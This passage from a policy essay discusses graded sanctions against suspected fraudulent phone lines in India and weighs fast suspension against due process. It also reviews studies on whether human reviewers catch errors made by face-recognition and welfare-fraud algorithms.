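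Sign-off can become a formality. Three outside or semi-independent reviewers approved Amsterdam's Smart Check before its live pilot showed new biases. Approvers should therefore base their decision on the measured results of the last stage, not on a description of how the system ought to work.

### Choosing the mildest sanction that works

Operators have options short of permanently cutting off a line. They can warn the people it calls that it may be fraudulent, limit its outgoing traffic (for example, to a few new numbers a day), or suspend it temporarily. India's spam rules cap a repeat offender's use for six months.

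The table uses invented harm scores to show how the threshold rises. Permanently cutting off a genuine subscriber causes 400 units of harm and permanently cutting off a fraudster prevents 100, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.8.

| Sanction | Harm to a genuine subscriber | Harm prevented if the line is fraudulent | *p* needed, compared with doing nothing | *p* needed, compared with the next milder sanction |
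|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | 10 | 70 | 13% | 15% |
| Temporary suspension | 60 | 90 | 40% | 71% |
| Permanent cutoff | 400 | 100 | 80% | 97% |

The last column should guide the agency. No one can commit fraud from a suspended line, so making the cutoff permanent prevents little extra fraud, but a genuine subscriber would lose the number for good. With these scores, an official who is 85% sure should suspend the line, although 85% would justify a permanent cutoff if the only alternative were doing nothing. The exact figures depend on the invented scores, but the pattern should hold wherever a temporary measure stops most of the fraud.

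How much a restriction harms genuine subscribers depends heavily on which services still work. A restricted line should still reach the emergency services and the operator's helpline. It should also receive calls, so that an ambulance crew can ring back, and the one-time passwords that banks send. Fraudsters can use one-time passwords to register new messaging or bank accounts, so banks and apps could refuse new registrations from a number under review while letting existing customers log in. The government could flag these numbers through India's data-sharing platform, but it would have to tell recipients not to freeze the whole account.

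Linking messaging apps to SIMs (SIM-binding) makes this more urgent, because suspending a SIM might then also cut off the messaging account. The business and consumer groups asked to limit SIM-binding to risky accounts, which follows the same idea as a graded sanction.

### The case for speed

People who favour immediate cutoffs have a strong argument against most of these limits. A scammer can empty an account minutes after a victim reads out a code. Advance notice gives the scammer time to switch SIMs, and each day of delay means more people are defrauded, though they never agreed to take that risk to protect other people's phone lines.

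Suppose 90% of 10,000 flagged lines are fraudulent and each of those is used to defraud one person a month. Waiting 30 days for replies would spare 1,000 genuine subscribers a suspension but expose 9,000 people to fraud. The batch cap looks even worse on this view, because at 40,000 lines a week operators would have needed more than four years to disconnect the 8.8 million lines in India's official total.

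Part of this problem can be solved by starting with quick, reversible measures and taking longer over permanent ones. When victims report a number, the operator limits its outgoing traffic within minutes, and banks hold suspicious payments to accounts linked to it. If an official finds good grounds, the operator suspends the line for a few days, and the suspension expires unless an official renews it with reasons. The subscriber gets notice and a chance to reply only after the line is suspended. A permanent cutoff needs new evidence beyond the original flag. In the example, most of the 9,000 people would escape, and the 1,000 genuine subscribers would lose a few days of outgoing calls.

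India already has part of this in the ministry's fraud-risk score, which banks can use to delay a payment. Delaying one payment is far milder than ending a phone service, and it happens just as money is about to move.

The cap is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because speed matters mainly for live scams, which are a small part of a backlog of old photo matches. If the cap is tight, the department can start with lines that people reported this week.

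The fast-then-slow approach still has several weaknesses:

- **A reversible cutoff can do irreversible harm.** Restoring a line after three days doesn't bring back a job offer or a call from a hospital.
- **Temporary measures tend to last.** Officials who are behind with their reviews will be tempted to renew every suspension, and automatic expiry has the opposite fault of giving lines back to scammers when staff are overloaded.
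- **Quick action can be abused.** A trader could get a rival's number suspended by arranging a few false reports in the busiest week of the year.
- **A suspension warns a criminal as clearly as a notice does.** It stops that SIM, but he can still switch to another.
- **Fast errors can also be very large.** A bad rule that suspends a million lines for three days does great damage before anybody appeals, so automatic stops have to cover temporary measures too.

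Whether to cap emergency suspensions is the hardest point to resolve. A strict batch cap would leave some live scams running, but without a cap the agency could suspend millions of lines. One compromise is to let emergency suspensions exceed the cap only for numbers that several unconnected people have recently reported. A face match or a missed deadline alone would not qualify.

A cap might cost less if the threat of checks deters fraud. In *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs*, Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2026) model an agency that can audit claimants at a cost and fine those who misreport. They find that even a modest audit budget can discourage cheating and save enough money to cover the audits. In a simpler calculation, someone who would gain *G* by cheating and pay a fine of 9*G* if caught has no financial reason to cheat once the chance of an audit passes one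 in ten.

This works for people whom the state can identify and fine, but a scammer with forged papers loses only a cheap SIM. The sellers who register those SIMs have shops, licences and commissions to lose, so random checks on a small share of each seller's activations could deter some fraud without cutting off any subscribers.

### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Delaying permanent disconnection protects subscribers only if the officials who decide on it can tell wrong flags from correct ones. Governments often present human review as the main safeguard, but the research on it is mixed.

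For face matches, the best evidence comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 801 untrained people pairs of photos that commercial face-recognition programs had scored as similar. Each participant saw three pairs showing the same person and nine showing different people. For the nine, the researchers picked the most confusing pairs from each of three ranges of strictness.

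At the loosest settings, which falsely matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of strangers, reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of those pairs as the same person. At the strictest settings, which falsely matched between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. The false matches that remain at strict settings are between people who look very alike. Strict settings are still much better, since they cut the program's false matches about a hundredfold while the reviewers' error rate rose two and a half times.

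Reviewers also rejected a third of the pairs that did show the same person. Suppose ASTR produces 1,000 matches, of which 800 are right. At the reviewers' error rates under the strict setting, one reviewer would confirm 536 of the correct matches and 42 of the wrong ones, which raises precision from 80% to 93% but loses 264 real cases. If two people had to confirm each match, as the EU's AI Act will require for biometric identification, and their errors were independent, precision would reach about 98% but more than half of the real cases would be lost. Their errors are probably not independent, because two people are likely to misjudge the same pairs.

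India's reviewers might do better than this in some cases, since anyone can recognise a photo that a seller has used 500 times. But they might do worse in others, because a nationwide search needs a far stricter threshold than any in the experiment, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse as thresholds tighten. The experiment also left out twins, used good photographs and did not tell reviewers what the program had decided.

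Knowing the program's answer can make people defer to it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that its 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI's advice as readily as a fair one's. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green's survey of 41 such policies, concludes that people are generally poor at overseeing algorithms. For example, police in London overestimated how many face matches were correct. Green proposes that agencies be required to show in advance that their human checks work.

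*Better Together?* (2025), however, reports a child-protection experiment in which staff without an algorithm selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. The gap was smaller among staff who could see the algorithm's advice, and the researchers estimated that it was also smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone. Experts may improve decisions more when they have information about a case that the software lacks.

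*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews studies in which people trusted algorithms too much and others in which they stopped trusting them after seeing a mistake. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), overloaded staff sometimes stop responding to recommendations and sometimes rely on them too heavily. Caseworkers may also defer to a tool because it seems merely to apply the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises this risk about Avola, a decision-support tool in a public algorithm register, based on a plausible scenario from a workshop exercise, not a measurement.

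The welfare cases suggest that new information matters more than having a person make the decision. HMRC staff made each decision to stop a child benefit payment, but they did so without a payroll check, and 59% of the families were eligible. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that investigators had handled. It said most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Wage records could hardly show intent. Michigan's appeal judges, who often heard facts the agency had never seen, reversed or modified 41% of the decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016.

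A reviewer of an ASTR flag should therefore see the original application and the line's history and, where possible, speak to the person who uses the phone. This evidence adds much more than looking at the same two photographs again.

Agencies can measure whether human review catches errors. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* judges oversight by how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, but that rate means little unless an agency compares it with the error rate in a random sample of flags. If the sample shows that 10% of 100,000 flags are wrong and reviewers reject 1,000 flags, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. Until an agency makes this comparison, it should assume that its reviewers catch no errors when it calculates *p*.
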